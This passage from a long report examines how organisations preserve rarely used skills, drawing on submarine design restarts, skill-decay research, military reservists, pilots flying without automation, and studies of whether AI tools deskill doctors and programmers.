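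But lost skill was only one of Astute's problems. Many approved suppliers had left the industry, so parts the designers had expected to reuse were no longer available. The ministry had cut its own staff at the yard from 50 to four and handed responsibility for the design to GEC Marconi, which had never designed a submarine. The yard changed owners three times in less than five years. The ministry and the company expected new design software to save labour, but it needed extensive changes before anyone could use it for a submarine. The contract also paid the yard for the amount of pipe and cable it installed, so workers installed pipes before the design was finished and later had to tear them out.

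The original price was unrealistic too. The ministry had chosen GEC Marconi's bid over a higher one from the yard's previous owners, who had allowed for rising costs at suppliers that had not made submarine equipment for years. Negotiators then cut the reserve for unexpected problems from £451 million to £133 million. Part of the 53% overrun therefore reflects a price that nobody could have met. RAND did not say how much each cause contributed, and there may be no good way to tell, because the causes made one another worse. For example, a ministry with more experience might have noticed that its inexperienced contractor was in trouble.

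RAND drew a milder lesson than that work should never stop. It accepted that the gap had eroded the industry's skills, but it criticized the ministry for not foreseeing this or budgeting for rebuilding. A government that knows what a restart will cost can reasonably decide to pay for one.

### How many designers to keep

In 2007 the US Navy had no nuclear submarine design under way for the first time since it began designing them, according to RAND's *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007). RAND compared keeping more designers than the remaining work required with letting the workforce shrink and rebuilding it for the next class. It looked for the workforce size that would make the next design cheapest, including the cost of the gap.

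A company that keeps a designer through a gap pays a salary for every year of it, while a company that lets the designer go must later find and train a replacement, who works slowly at first. Suppose, with invented figures, that the gap lasts five years, and that a replacement loses the equivalent of three years' work while learning and takes up one year of a veteran's time. Letting the designer go then looks slightly cheaper than paying five years' salary. But if the company lets hundreds go, there are too few veterans to teach the newcomers, the next design runs late, and everyone else on the programme has to be paid for longer. The first people a company keeps therefore save it a great deal and later ones save less, and the smallest workforce worth keeping is reached when one more person would no longer be worth the salary.

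RAND's *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* assumed that the next design would start in 2014 and take 15 years, and found that sustaining a core of designers and engineers would be cheaper than rebuilding one. It put the best minimum at about 800 people for Electric Boat. DefenceTalk reported a minimum of about 1,050 for the other American submarine yard, then owned by Northrop Grumman. RAND also suggested avoiding the gap in design work by starting in 2009 and spreading the design over 20 years, but threats and technology may change so much in that time that the submarine is out of date when it enters service.

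Schank, Riposo and colleagues (2005) gave Britain similar advice in *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1*. They recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep a core of designers, engineers and draughtsmen when demand was low, settle the timing of future contracts as soon as possible, and work towards collaboration with other countries.

The method is useful because it replaces a general fear of losing skill with a number that people can argue about. But the number comes from a model and, as RAND acknowledged, depends on the assumptions. If a government postpones the next class by five years, it has to pay the core for five more years, and if it cancels the class, much of the money spent on the core is wasted. Counting people also deals better with generational loss than with skill decay, because eight hundred designers can still get out of practice if they have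 nothing difficult to design, as Barrow's designers did when they worked on surface ships.

### When real work is too narrow

The main objection to relying on continuous work is that it preserves only the skills it uses. Barrow was still building Vanguard submarines for much of the time between the two designs, so its workers had real production and a demanding customer, but repeating a design gave nobody practice at starting a new one. Y-12 likewise never closed as a weapons plant, but the Fogbank facility was its first new manufacturing facility in thirty years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments.

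Warhead refurbishments are similarly narrow, and deadlines can make them narrower. When NNSA refurbished two versions of the B61 bomb, it planned to reuse a critical material instead of making more. Tests suggested that the old material was unsuitable, so the agency tried to develop an alternative, but it overran its budget by $11 million and could not produce it. It managed without the alternative because the military relaxed some objectives, retired bombs supplied more of the old material, and the number of bombs to refurbish fell by more than two-thirds. The agency finished on schedule in November 2008, with some objectives unmet.

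The managers were right to use what was available, because their job was to deliver bombs. In an exercise, though, the organisers can insist on the difficult part even when there is an easy way round it. This is a good reason for a large organisation to combine real work, which shows whether people can satisfy a customer, with exercises that cover what the customer hasn't ordered lately.

### How close to a finished product

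The restarts suggest that exercises should come closer to a finished product, accepted for use, than the people running them would like. Fogbank's pilot plant taught staff useful techniques, but the worst problem appeared in the final batches from the full-scale facility. Some of Astute's faults emerged only after launch. Los Alamos carried out dry runs years before it produced an accepted pit, and regular production took even longer.

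These examples probably make restarts look worse than they usually are, because auditors and researchers study programmes that are in trouble. A factory that resumes an old product without difficulty is rarely the subject of a report to Congress. The examples still show that mistakes often came to light after a cheaper exercise would have ended.

Acceptance matters because it lets someone outside the team reject the work. Before Y-12 could resume making its alloy, experts from Livermore and Los Alamos examined the process and the finished material. An exercise could include the same review even if the product went into storage. Nobody would have to accept the National Academies' proposed prototypes for service, so building them would test whether people can make a design once, but not whether they can make it repeatedly to a customer's satisfaction.

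Letting people finish real work is politically harder for weapons, because a finished and accepted pit is part of a weapon, whatever its makers call the exercise. Submarines are too expensive to build for practice. It is much easier to let people finish some of the real work when the product is small and harmless, such as a decision on an ordinary public case. Organisations with expensive products might complete one acceptable unit or component every few years and accept that a return to full production will still take time. They would have to budget for that time in advance, which Britain failed to do for Astute, and have the buildings ready before the relearning is due to start.

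## How long a skill can rest between exercises

The shrine at Ise is rebuilt every twenty years, yet people in psychologists' experiments often lose half of what they gained from training within about a year. These facts are compatible because they involve different kinds of loss. An individual's skill decays over weeks or months, though practice slows the decay. Losing a skill between generations takes years or decades, depending on how long people need to learn the work and how long they stay.

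Ise's rebuilding cycle is short enough for each generation of carpenters to teach the next, but far too long to keep their skills from fading on its own. They stay in practice by working on other traditional buildings in between. Some people have no such work to keep them in practice. Gawron (2019), in *The Doing*, a review of research on skill retention, notes that some military tasks may never come up for real in anyone's career.

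### What people lose in a year

The fullest recent evidence on skill decay is *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis in Psychological Bulletin that pools 1,344 results from 457 reports. In a typical study, researchers taught people a task, tested them at the end of training, and tested them again after a period without regular practice.

The meta-analysis gives the loss in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. Performance fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month when researchers measured accuracy, and by 0.06 when they measured speed or a mixture of the two. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation behind the article, estimates that people lose a full standard deviation of accuracy in nine to twelve months. By then, someone who was average at the end of training would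 do better than only about 16 in 100 newly trained people.

Half of the improvement from training disappeared after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed measures. This means that the average person had slipped halfway back to where she was before training, not that half the people would fail a test or that everyone would make twice as many mistakes. The 6.5 months can be calculated from Tatel's figures. Training improved accuracy by about 1.5 standard deviations, so half the gain is 0.75. The line that best fits the results starts with a loss of 0.25, and losing the other 0.5 at 0.08 a month takes a little over six months.

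If this straight-line trend continued, all the gain in accuracy would be lost after about sixteen months, but there is little evidence for intervals that long. Of the 493 retention intervals in Tatel's main analysis, 218 were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year. Tatel left out the two longest, of five and ten years, because they would have distorted the calculation.

Tatel's straight line may also be the wrong shape. Stothard and Nicholson's review for the Australian army, *Skill Acquisition and Retention in Training* (2001), found that people usually forget quickly at first and then more slowly. Army instructors also thought soldiers lost more in the first two months than between the sixth and the eighth. Tatel tried curves, but the ones that fitted the accuracy results better implied that people at some point improve without practice, so Tatel kept the straight line.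 The shape matters for planning exercises because, if forgetting slows over time, someone who has been away for three years may be little worse than someone who has been away for one.

### Time is a poor guide by itself

Earlier meta-analyses also found that skills fade, but their results differ on how regularly. For the best known, published in 1998, the psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues used 189 data points from 53 articles. The loss grew from almost nothing on the first day to more than one standard deviation after a year, although only three data points were from intervals that long. In between, according to the results that Tatel reprints, people had lost about 1.0 standard deviation within a week but only 0.65 after one to three months, which makes sense only if the short and long studies tested different things.

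Tatel repeated the 1998 analysis using only older studies of skills with a physical component. This lowered the estimated loss of accuracy within a week from 1.0 to 0.13. Much of the rapid early forgetting in the 1998 paper therefore probably came from tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which few jobs involve.

*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* is closer to ordinary work. It combined 111 results from research relevant to workplace training and found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations. For intervals longer than a day, the average loss ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, with no clear linear relationship to time. Longer intervals were associated with greater loss after the analysis accounted for other factors, but a manager can't predict the loss from elapsed time alone. According to Tatel, none of the intervals was longer than 180 days.

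Even in the larger 2023 analysis, the length of the interval explained only about 14% of the variation in accuracy results and 5% of the variation in speed results. Accuracy declined more slowly on real-world tasks than on artificial laboratory tasks, and performance on complex tasks tended to decline less than on simple ones. The monthly figures show that unused skills fade within months, but they are too crude to set a timetable for a particular job.

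### Casework and other mental skills

The 2025 figures don't transfer directly to casework or legal judgment because they cover only skills with a physical component. Tatel excluded studies in which people only recited a procedure or answered multiple-choice questions. Deciding whether someone qualifies for a benefit involves almost no physical work except typing.

Some evidence suggests that office skills may fade at least as fast. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* reports that people lost the most skill on tasks with moderate mental demands and almost no physical ones, which describes much routine paperwork. They lost the least on physically demanding tasks that needed little thought. Stothard and Nicholson cite one study in which scores for applying the principles of oceanography fell by 21% in four weeks, and another in which basic problem-solving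 fell by 16% in eight weeks. But they also found that earlier reviews disagreed about whether mental or physical skills last longer.

The nearest military equivalent to office work is probably operating the software that armies use to send orders and track vehicles. Operators work through menus in a set order, and the only physical skill is moving a pointer or touching a screen. *The Training, Retention, and Assessment of Digital Skills* (Goodwin, 2006) reports that users consistently described these skills as perishable. However, Goodwin found surprisingly little data to support this view, and one Army report expressed doubt about it.

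Judging a difficult case is also very different from finding the right menu. An experienced official may forget a form number in a month but still notice inconsistencies in an applicant's story years later. The law may also have changed in the meantime, so she could remember everything and still get the answer wrong. Research on simple tasks provides little evidence about either possibility.

### Slowing the loss

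People keep a skill longer if they go on practising after they first get it right, which psychologists call overlearning. Stothard and Nicholson describe a meta-analysis that found people needed at least 50% extra practice to benefit. A trainee who took ten attempts to pass a test, for example, would need at least five more. Adding 100% helped more, and adding 150% helped more still.

Overlearning suits stable tasks best. Goodwin advises against overtraining digital skills during initial instruction. That may be sensible, since he also notes that developers constantly move the buttons and menus. A soldier who has drilled one version until it is automatic may find a different version in her unit.

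Refreshers work too, especially if people again practise past the first success. In Tatel's analysis, accuracy fell more slowly among people who had even occasional chances to perform the task. Deciding what standard to maintain is harder. Stothard and Nicholson built a simple model in which training starts whenever proficiency falls below a minimum and stops when it reaches a maximum. With a forgetting curve that flattens over time, doubling the required proficiency more than doubled the time spent in training. They made up the curves to show how much such models depend on them, so the result is only an illustration, but it suggests that keeping everyone near their best could take a great deal of training time.

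It may also be unnecessary, because people relearn a skill faster than they learned it. The evidence for very long gaps comes mainly from psychologists who experimented on themselves. According to Tatel, Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained over 11 days. Hill tested how fast he could relearn typing after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80. In these early studies, people had lost some of their skill but regained it in less time than they had taken to learn it. Experiments on so few people can't establish a general rate of decline, but the results are hard to reconcile with a line that reaches zero in sixteen months.

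An organisation can therefore tolerate more skill decay if it will get more warning before the skill is needed. A soldier has nine seconds to put on a gas mask, which leaves no time to relearn how. Ise's builders have eight years to prepare for a transfer, which is plenty of time for a carpenter who is out of practice to work on an unusual joint, provided someone can show him what it should look like.

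### Predicting what soldiers forget

The US Army Research Institute developed the User's Decision Aid to help commanders decide which tasks need refreshers soonest. As Stothard and Nicholson explain, a trainer answers a set of questions about a task, such as how many steps it has, whether they must come in a fixed order, whether each step reminds the soldier of the next, and whether there is a checklist. Each answer is worth a number of points, and the trainer looks up the total in a table to find the percentage of soldiers who should still be able to do the task after a given time. For a task that scores 120 points, the predicted figure is 45% two weeks after soldiers last practised it.

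Its designers first chose task features that seemed likely to affect forgetting. They then gave each feature a scale and weights, checked whether different raters agreed, compared the ratings with retention data, and revised the scales. Eight features accounted for 79% of the variation in how much soldiers retained after two months, and a smaller share after four months.

However, only one study has compared the method's predictions with what soldiers could actually do. The scores correlated with performance, but soldiers remembered more than the method predicted, and the error grew with the interval. The method's questions also leave out how well people first learned the task, which is one of the strongest influences on how long they retain it. In a study for the US Navy, the research organisation CNA similarly noted that sailors may seem to have forgotten a skill that they never learned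 correctly.

According to the research behind the method, soldiers tend to forget steps that nothing in the task reminds them of, including many safety steps. Instructors told Stothard and Nicholson that soldiers "can shoot but they can't shoot safely". Even without the table, it makes sense to concentrate a short refresher on such steps, or to add a checklist so that people don't have to remember them.

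### The reservists of 1991

The Gulf War gave the Army an unusual chance to see how well unused skills last. In January 1991 it recalled members of the Individual Ready Reserve, former soldiers who no longer belong to a unit and mostly get no training. The Army had little idea how much skill they had kept. GAO's *Individual Ready Reserve* found that the Army had not followed a Department of Defense directive to determine how far these people's skills had decayed, decide when they needed refresher training, and begin providing it by fiscal year 1988.

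*The Mobilization of Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Infantrymen During Operation DESERT STORM* (Evans, 1992) followed a company of 241 light infantrymen through refresher training in Georgia. Most did well and showed little apparent decay in basic skills such as marksmanship, although their fitness was less impressive. Evans also summarises his colleagues' broader study of test scores from 6,390 recalled soldiers in many specialities. Job knowledge, measured by written tests, declined mostly within six months, while weapons skill declined mostly after ten months. This is another hint that mental skills may decay first.

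The soldiers' opinions of their own skill were a good indicator of their performance, unlike the National Guard commanders' ratings of their brigades. This may be because a private risked nothing by answering a researcher's questionnaire honestly.

The Army had recalled only people who had left within the past year, so the tests could not show what happens later. In *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve*, Wisher, Kern and colleagues (1994) analysed results from a 1993 exercise for 76 volunteers from a group who had been out for between seven months and more than ten years. The volunteers took a written test, spent five days relearning tasks such as laying mines and tying knots, and took an equivalent test. Their average rose from 62% to 74% on questions about the engineering tasks in the course, which took up the last three days. It hardly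 changed on questions about the general soldiering tasks that the course also covered, and it stayed at 48% on questions about other material.

Time away had no systematic effect on people's scores before the course or on how much they gained from it. Experience and aptitude mattered more. After the course, 75% of those who had served a full tour passed, compared with 53% of those who had done only initial training. Among people with above-average aptitude scores, 93% passed, compared with 47% of the rest. Wisher and colleagues had expected veterans of a full tour to do better because years of use amount to overlearning.

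This is encouraging for organisations that recall former staff, but it doesn't mean that time away does no harm. Everyone in the exercise had been away for at least seven months. If most job knowledge disappears in the first six, as the 1991 results suggest, they had all passed the period of fastest loss. The participants were also volunteers, who may have been more confident than most. They took the practical tests straight after instruction, when, as Wisher and colleagues warn, a soldier may just be imitating the instructor.

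### Practising alone and practising together

Most dormant capabilities need a group of people, but there is very little research on how groups forget. *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition* (Arthur, Naber and colleagues, 2024) reports a search for papers on skill decay from 2012 to mid-2024, which found 67 about individuals and three about teams.

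In one experiment, 81 students in 27 teams of three trained on a computer simulation of an oil rig explosion. In team missions, one student directed the rig workers, another the helicopters and the third the boats. In individual missions, each student directed all three. Every mission lasted ten minutes, and players scored points for rescuing survivors and shutting off oil valves. After five hours of training over two days, the students stayed away for an average of 73 days.

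When they came back, the average individual score had dropped from 141 to 86, and the average team score from 279 to 211. But by the third mission of each kind, within a two-hour session, individuals were up to 162 and teams to 299, both higher than before the break.

Teams whose members first played a mission alone lost 35 points in their first team mission, while teams that went straight into a team mission lost 93. Practising as a team first made little difference to individuals, who lost about 54 points in either order. This is probably because someone playing alone has to relearn all three roles, whereas in a team mission she relearns only her own.

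The individual practice came at the end of the 73-day break, just before the team mission, so it helped the students relearn their skills but did not keep those skills from fading during the break. The sample was small, and each team had followed the same order in its original training, which may have contributed to the difference. Still, ten minutes of solo practice is easy to try before a group exercise.

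It probably won't replace the group exercise. Arthur, Naber and their co-authors cite laboratory work by Cooke and colleagues, in which teams controlling a simulated drone lost some of their coordination within ten weeks. Cooke and colleagues attributed the decline more to how team members interacted than to what each could do. Weapons designers and engineers had a similar problem when they had to relearn how to negotiate with one another.

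### Before the teachers leave

None of this research sets a limit on the cycle at Ise, because generational loss depends on careers and not on memory. Simple arithmetic gives a rough limit. Suppose a person needs *t* years to learn the work, finishing with her first full exercise, and stays for *L* years in all. The next exercise comes *T* years after the first, and she has to lead it. She will then have been there for *t* + *T* years, so she can do it only if

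*t* + *T* ≤ *L*, or *T* ≤ *L* − *t*.

If a carpenter works for 45 years and needs five to learn, the cycle can be at most 40 years, so a twenty-year cycle fits easily. In an office where people also need five years to learn but stay in a post for only ten, the longest possible cycle is five years. If Ise's carpenters left after ten years and never came back, a twenty-year cycle would mean training a full crew of beginners every time.

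The limit assumes recruits arrive at exactly the right moment. Someone who joins slightly too late to learn from one exercise waits almost a whole cycle for the next, and then another cycle before she can lead. For her, *t* + 2*T* must be no more than *L*, which halves the longest allowable cycle.

| Years in the work | Years to learn | Longest cycle if recruits arrive at the right time | Longest cycle if recruits arrive at any time |
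|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 40 | 20 |
| 45 | 10 | 35 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

The last column also gives the longest interval between exercises for an organisation that recruits at the right time but wants the skill to survive one cancelled exercise. If the skill takes five years to learn and a career lasts 45 years, a twenty-year cycle is just short enough. An office where people stay for ten years can absorb much less disruption from a budget cut or an election.

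Some people stay much longer than average, which helps a little. If a tenth of the staff leave every year, the average stay is about ten years, but around 7 in 100 recruits would still be there after 25 years, long enough to learn in one exercise and lead another twenty years later. With a five-year cycle, they would need to stay only ten years, and about 35 in 100 would. A large organisation might get by with 7 in 100, but a small one could easily lose the last person who remembered the previous exercise a month before the next. It could also bring back people who have moved to other jobs, as Ise does with carpenters, if it keeps track of them and they are willing to come.

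The formula gives the longest cycle that keeps a teacher on staff, but it does not account for how much of the skill she forgets. Someone who has not done a task since learning it five years ago may have lost most of her accuracy, though she would relearn it faster than a novice. An organisation without related work to keep people in practice therefore needs both full exercises, at intervals limited by staff turnover, and much more frequent short refreshers. For tasks that people must perform without warning, the refreshers probably need to come every few months.

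## Whether practice keeps people able to take over from automation

People can lose a skill without leaving the job if a machine takes over the part of the work that kept them in practice. Their employer may still expect them to step in when the machine fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why this expectation is often unrealistic. She wrote mainly about industrial control rooms, but most later research on the problem deals with pilots, doctors and programmers.

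### The hardest moments

According to Bainbridge, designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave people an arbitrary collection of other tasks. One of these is usually taking over when something goes wrong. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with a few well-timed actions. After months of only watching, the same operator may repeatedly overshoot and correct, so the process swings around its target. He then finds it hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his last move. He takes over only in abnormal conditions, which require more skill than usual, and by then his own skill has declined.

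An operator who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system also knows less about what the process is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but a sudden takeover leaves no time for that.

Bainbridge expected knowledge to fade too, because people remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching without practice leaves them with facts they barely understand and soon forget. Former manual operators were monitoring the automated systems of her day, and she reported a concern that these systems were "riding on their skills" and that later generations could not be expected to have them.

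### Doing, supervising and checking

Someone who does the work chooses each step and sees the result, while a supervisor only watches the machine choose. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, a supervisor cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

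Checking a sample of finished results removes the time pressure, but the checker still starts from an existing answer, as the reviewers at the weapons laboratories do, and she rarely sees a wrong one. If, for example, a machine gets one case in 100 wrong and an official checks 20 cases a week, she will see an error about once every five weeks and may well get into the habit of agreeing. She gets much better practice if she decides each case before seeing the machine's answer, because she does the work herself and gets feedback from the comparison.

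Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators if that was impossible. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so for extreme situations she recommended teaching general strategies rather than specific responses. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely need to intervene.

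### Pilots without their computers

Airline pilots are good subjects for testing Bainbridge's argument because many learned to fly by hand and then spent most of their careers with automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator for about five hours each. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying time. The researchers varied which systems the pilots could use, including the autopilot, which moves the controls, and the flight director, which shows what control movements to make.

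The pilots still controlled the aircraft fairly well by hand, though only two of the 16 said they practised at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director off. With both off during the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could easily be chance. They had more trouble with a mixture of manual and automatic control. When they broke off a landing and climbed away, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds while following the flight director by hand with automatic throttles, but only 2 of 32 without those aids.

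They did much worse at the thinking that manual flight requires. A flight management computer normally tracks the aircraft along its route. Without it, nearly all the pilots could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it. But seven were at least two nautical miles off in judging where to break off the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one completed the exercise without a navigation error.

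The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures. When an altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and half the pilots set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling readings in their airline's refresher training did no better, possibly because that training repeats a few familiar faults.

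Casner and colleagues compare these results with a 1971 study of pilots who had not flown for four months. Those pilots also kept most of their control skills but had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures. Pilots in the 2014 study were flying every month, but this had not preserved their skill at the mental tasks that the computer now did for them.

Supervising automation attentively might help pilots stay able to take over. About every two minutes, the researchers asked pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the flight management computer on, compared with 5% when they had to navigate themselves. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). But people who are inattentive by nature may both daydream more and make more mistakes, regardless of how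 automation has affected them. The study also had no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by hand, and the researchers had told the co-pilot not to point out problems, which a real co-pilot would do.

American rules on how long a pilot can go without flying reflect the difference between controlling a plane and thinking through a flight. As Casner and colleagues describe them, a pilot can still fly in good visibility without passengers after almost two years away, but can fly on instruments only after a gap of six months or less. These limits do little to counter the effects of automation, since airline pilots fly all the time. Since 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, has also required airline pilots to train in simulators for unreliable airspeed readings and for departures and arrivals flown by hand. Since 2013 it has encouraged airlines to let pilots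 fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions allow, but it sets no minimum. Even a pilot who follows this advice may leave navigation to the computer, and the pilots Casner and colleagues studied were weakest at navigation.

### Doctors on days without AI

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

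*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

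A fall of six percentage points would matter to patients, but AI may not have caused it. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so doctors may have been more rushed. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking. They still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but such adjustments cannot remove every difference between the periods.

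Two other results make lost skill a less convincing explanation. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they found before they had any AI, so something else may have lowered detection in the second period. The decline was also much larger among the five women in the group, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, whose drop from 25.2% to 22.4% could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that centres with unusually high rates at the start may have drifted back towards the average.

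If AI did contribute, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less able. Three months is a short time for someone to forget a task she has practised for decades and still performs every week. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Inattention would need a different remedy from skill decay, because a doctor who has stopped looking carefully doesn't necessarily need retraining.

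Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill among doctors in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of patients in the three phases. The seven less experienced doctors did so in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' final rate was about the same as their first.

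The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so this trial was not a replication of the Polish study, even though Yuichi Mori worked on both. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill might decline during AI use and recover afterwards. Their trial could also have missed a modest decline. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, and the group had gained more than a year of experience since the first phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

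A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), is closer to the Polish one in design. It followed one centre for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and the doctors who had been better at finding adenomas kept finding them at a high rate. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI makes doctors careless whenever it is off. In *Reply to Henry and East*, published in February 2026, the Japanese team cautioned that studies of the question differ too much in period, population and method to support definitive conclusions.

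The evidence for a lasting loss among experienced doctors is therefore weak. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of such a loss, the Polish one. But the doctors in Poland and Japan still had plenty of practice working without AI. In the second period of the Polish study, doctors performed 47% of examinations without it. These results therefore provide little evidence about doctors who almost never work unaided.

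### Learning a task with AI

Shen and Tamkin, researchers working with the AI company Anthropic, tested whether people acquire a skill at all if they learn it with AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), they randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and the assistant could write the complete solution to both. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind the library, reading code and finding errors in it.

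The AI group scored an average of 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The gap was widest on finding errors, the skill people would need most if they had to supervise a machine's code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic sells AI for programming, so it had no obvious reason to want this result.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they worked with it. Participants who handed over the whole job averaged 39% on the quiz, and those who kept asking the AI to fix their errors averaged 24%. Those who let it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. The groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers might have scored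 well anyway.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, found a similar gap with a newer kind of tool. They asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game, some with an agent that edited their code directly and others with a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The students with the agent produced more accurate games but understood their own code much less well. When they later had to extend it without the agent, they did slightly better than the chatbot group, but only because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

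The effect also appears outside programming. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. AI improved their results while they had it, but afterwards they performed worse on their own and were more likely to give up. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people could ask for AI help in the middle phase. They used it more when it cost them less, and those who asked for it did worse once it was removed. This comparison is weaker evidence than Liu's trials because people who were struggling may have been more likely to ask.

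Over longer periods the evidence is more mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records pointed more strongly to reliance on AI tended to improve more slowly, but not if they were on the rosters of major contests. One explanation is that contests without AI select people who use AI to practise more rather than as a substitute for practice. If so, an organisation could let trainees use AI as long as it regularly tested them without AI.

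### What recruits never learn

Automation is a greater threat to new entrants than to experts, because experts who are out of practice can relearn work that a recruit who has always had the machine never learned. Casner and colleagues attribute their pilots' continued ability to control an aircraft to thorough early training, and they caution that the result may not hold if airlines reduce that training.

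When recruits learn poorly, staff turnover causes skills to be lost from one generation of staff to the next. If a tenth of an office's staff left every year and every recruit learned the job with a machine, after ten years about 35% of the staff would ever have done the work unaided. After twenty years the share would be about 12%, even if no veteran had forgotten anything.

Managers might not notice, because the recruits' work would look fine. In Balepur's experiment, students who knew little about web programming submitted code as accurate as the more knowledgeable students' code when they had the agent. The difference showed only when the researchers asked the students to explain their code.

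The Norwegian trial is somewhat reassuring about less experienced doctors, who found more polyps with AI and were no worse afterwards. But all of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. They had learned the basics without AI, which a complete beginner may no longer have a chance to do.

Some skills may not be worth preserving. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive quoted in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), used to worry that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, "they don't need to open the belly", because they can handle many of the complications with the newer methods. His example is a good reason not to keep every old skill out of habit. But it depends on the new method offering a way to recover from failure,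 and surgeons could not have known in advance that it would.

### Switching the machine off

The surest way to find out whether people can take over from automation is to switch it off while they work. The Polish trial did this on scheduled days, and nobody would have seen the fall in detection without them. Most hospitals have no such routine. At the meeting where Chehade spoke, Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, said that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals have begun adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement.

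Workers may want manual practice more than their managers do. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night when no managers were there. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to the people who have it. A job that is only monitoring is boring but carries a lot of responsibility, and gives people no chance to maintain the abilities they would need in an emergency.

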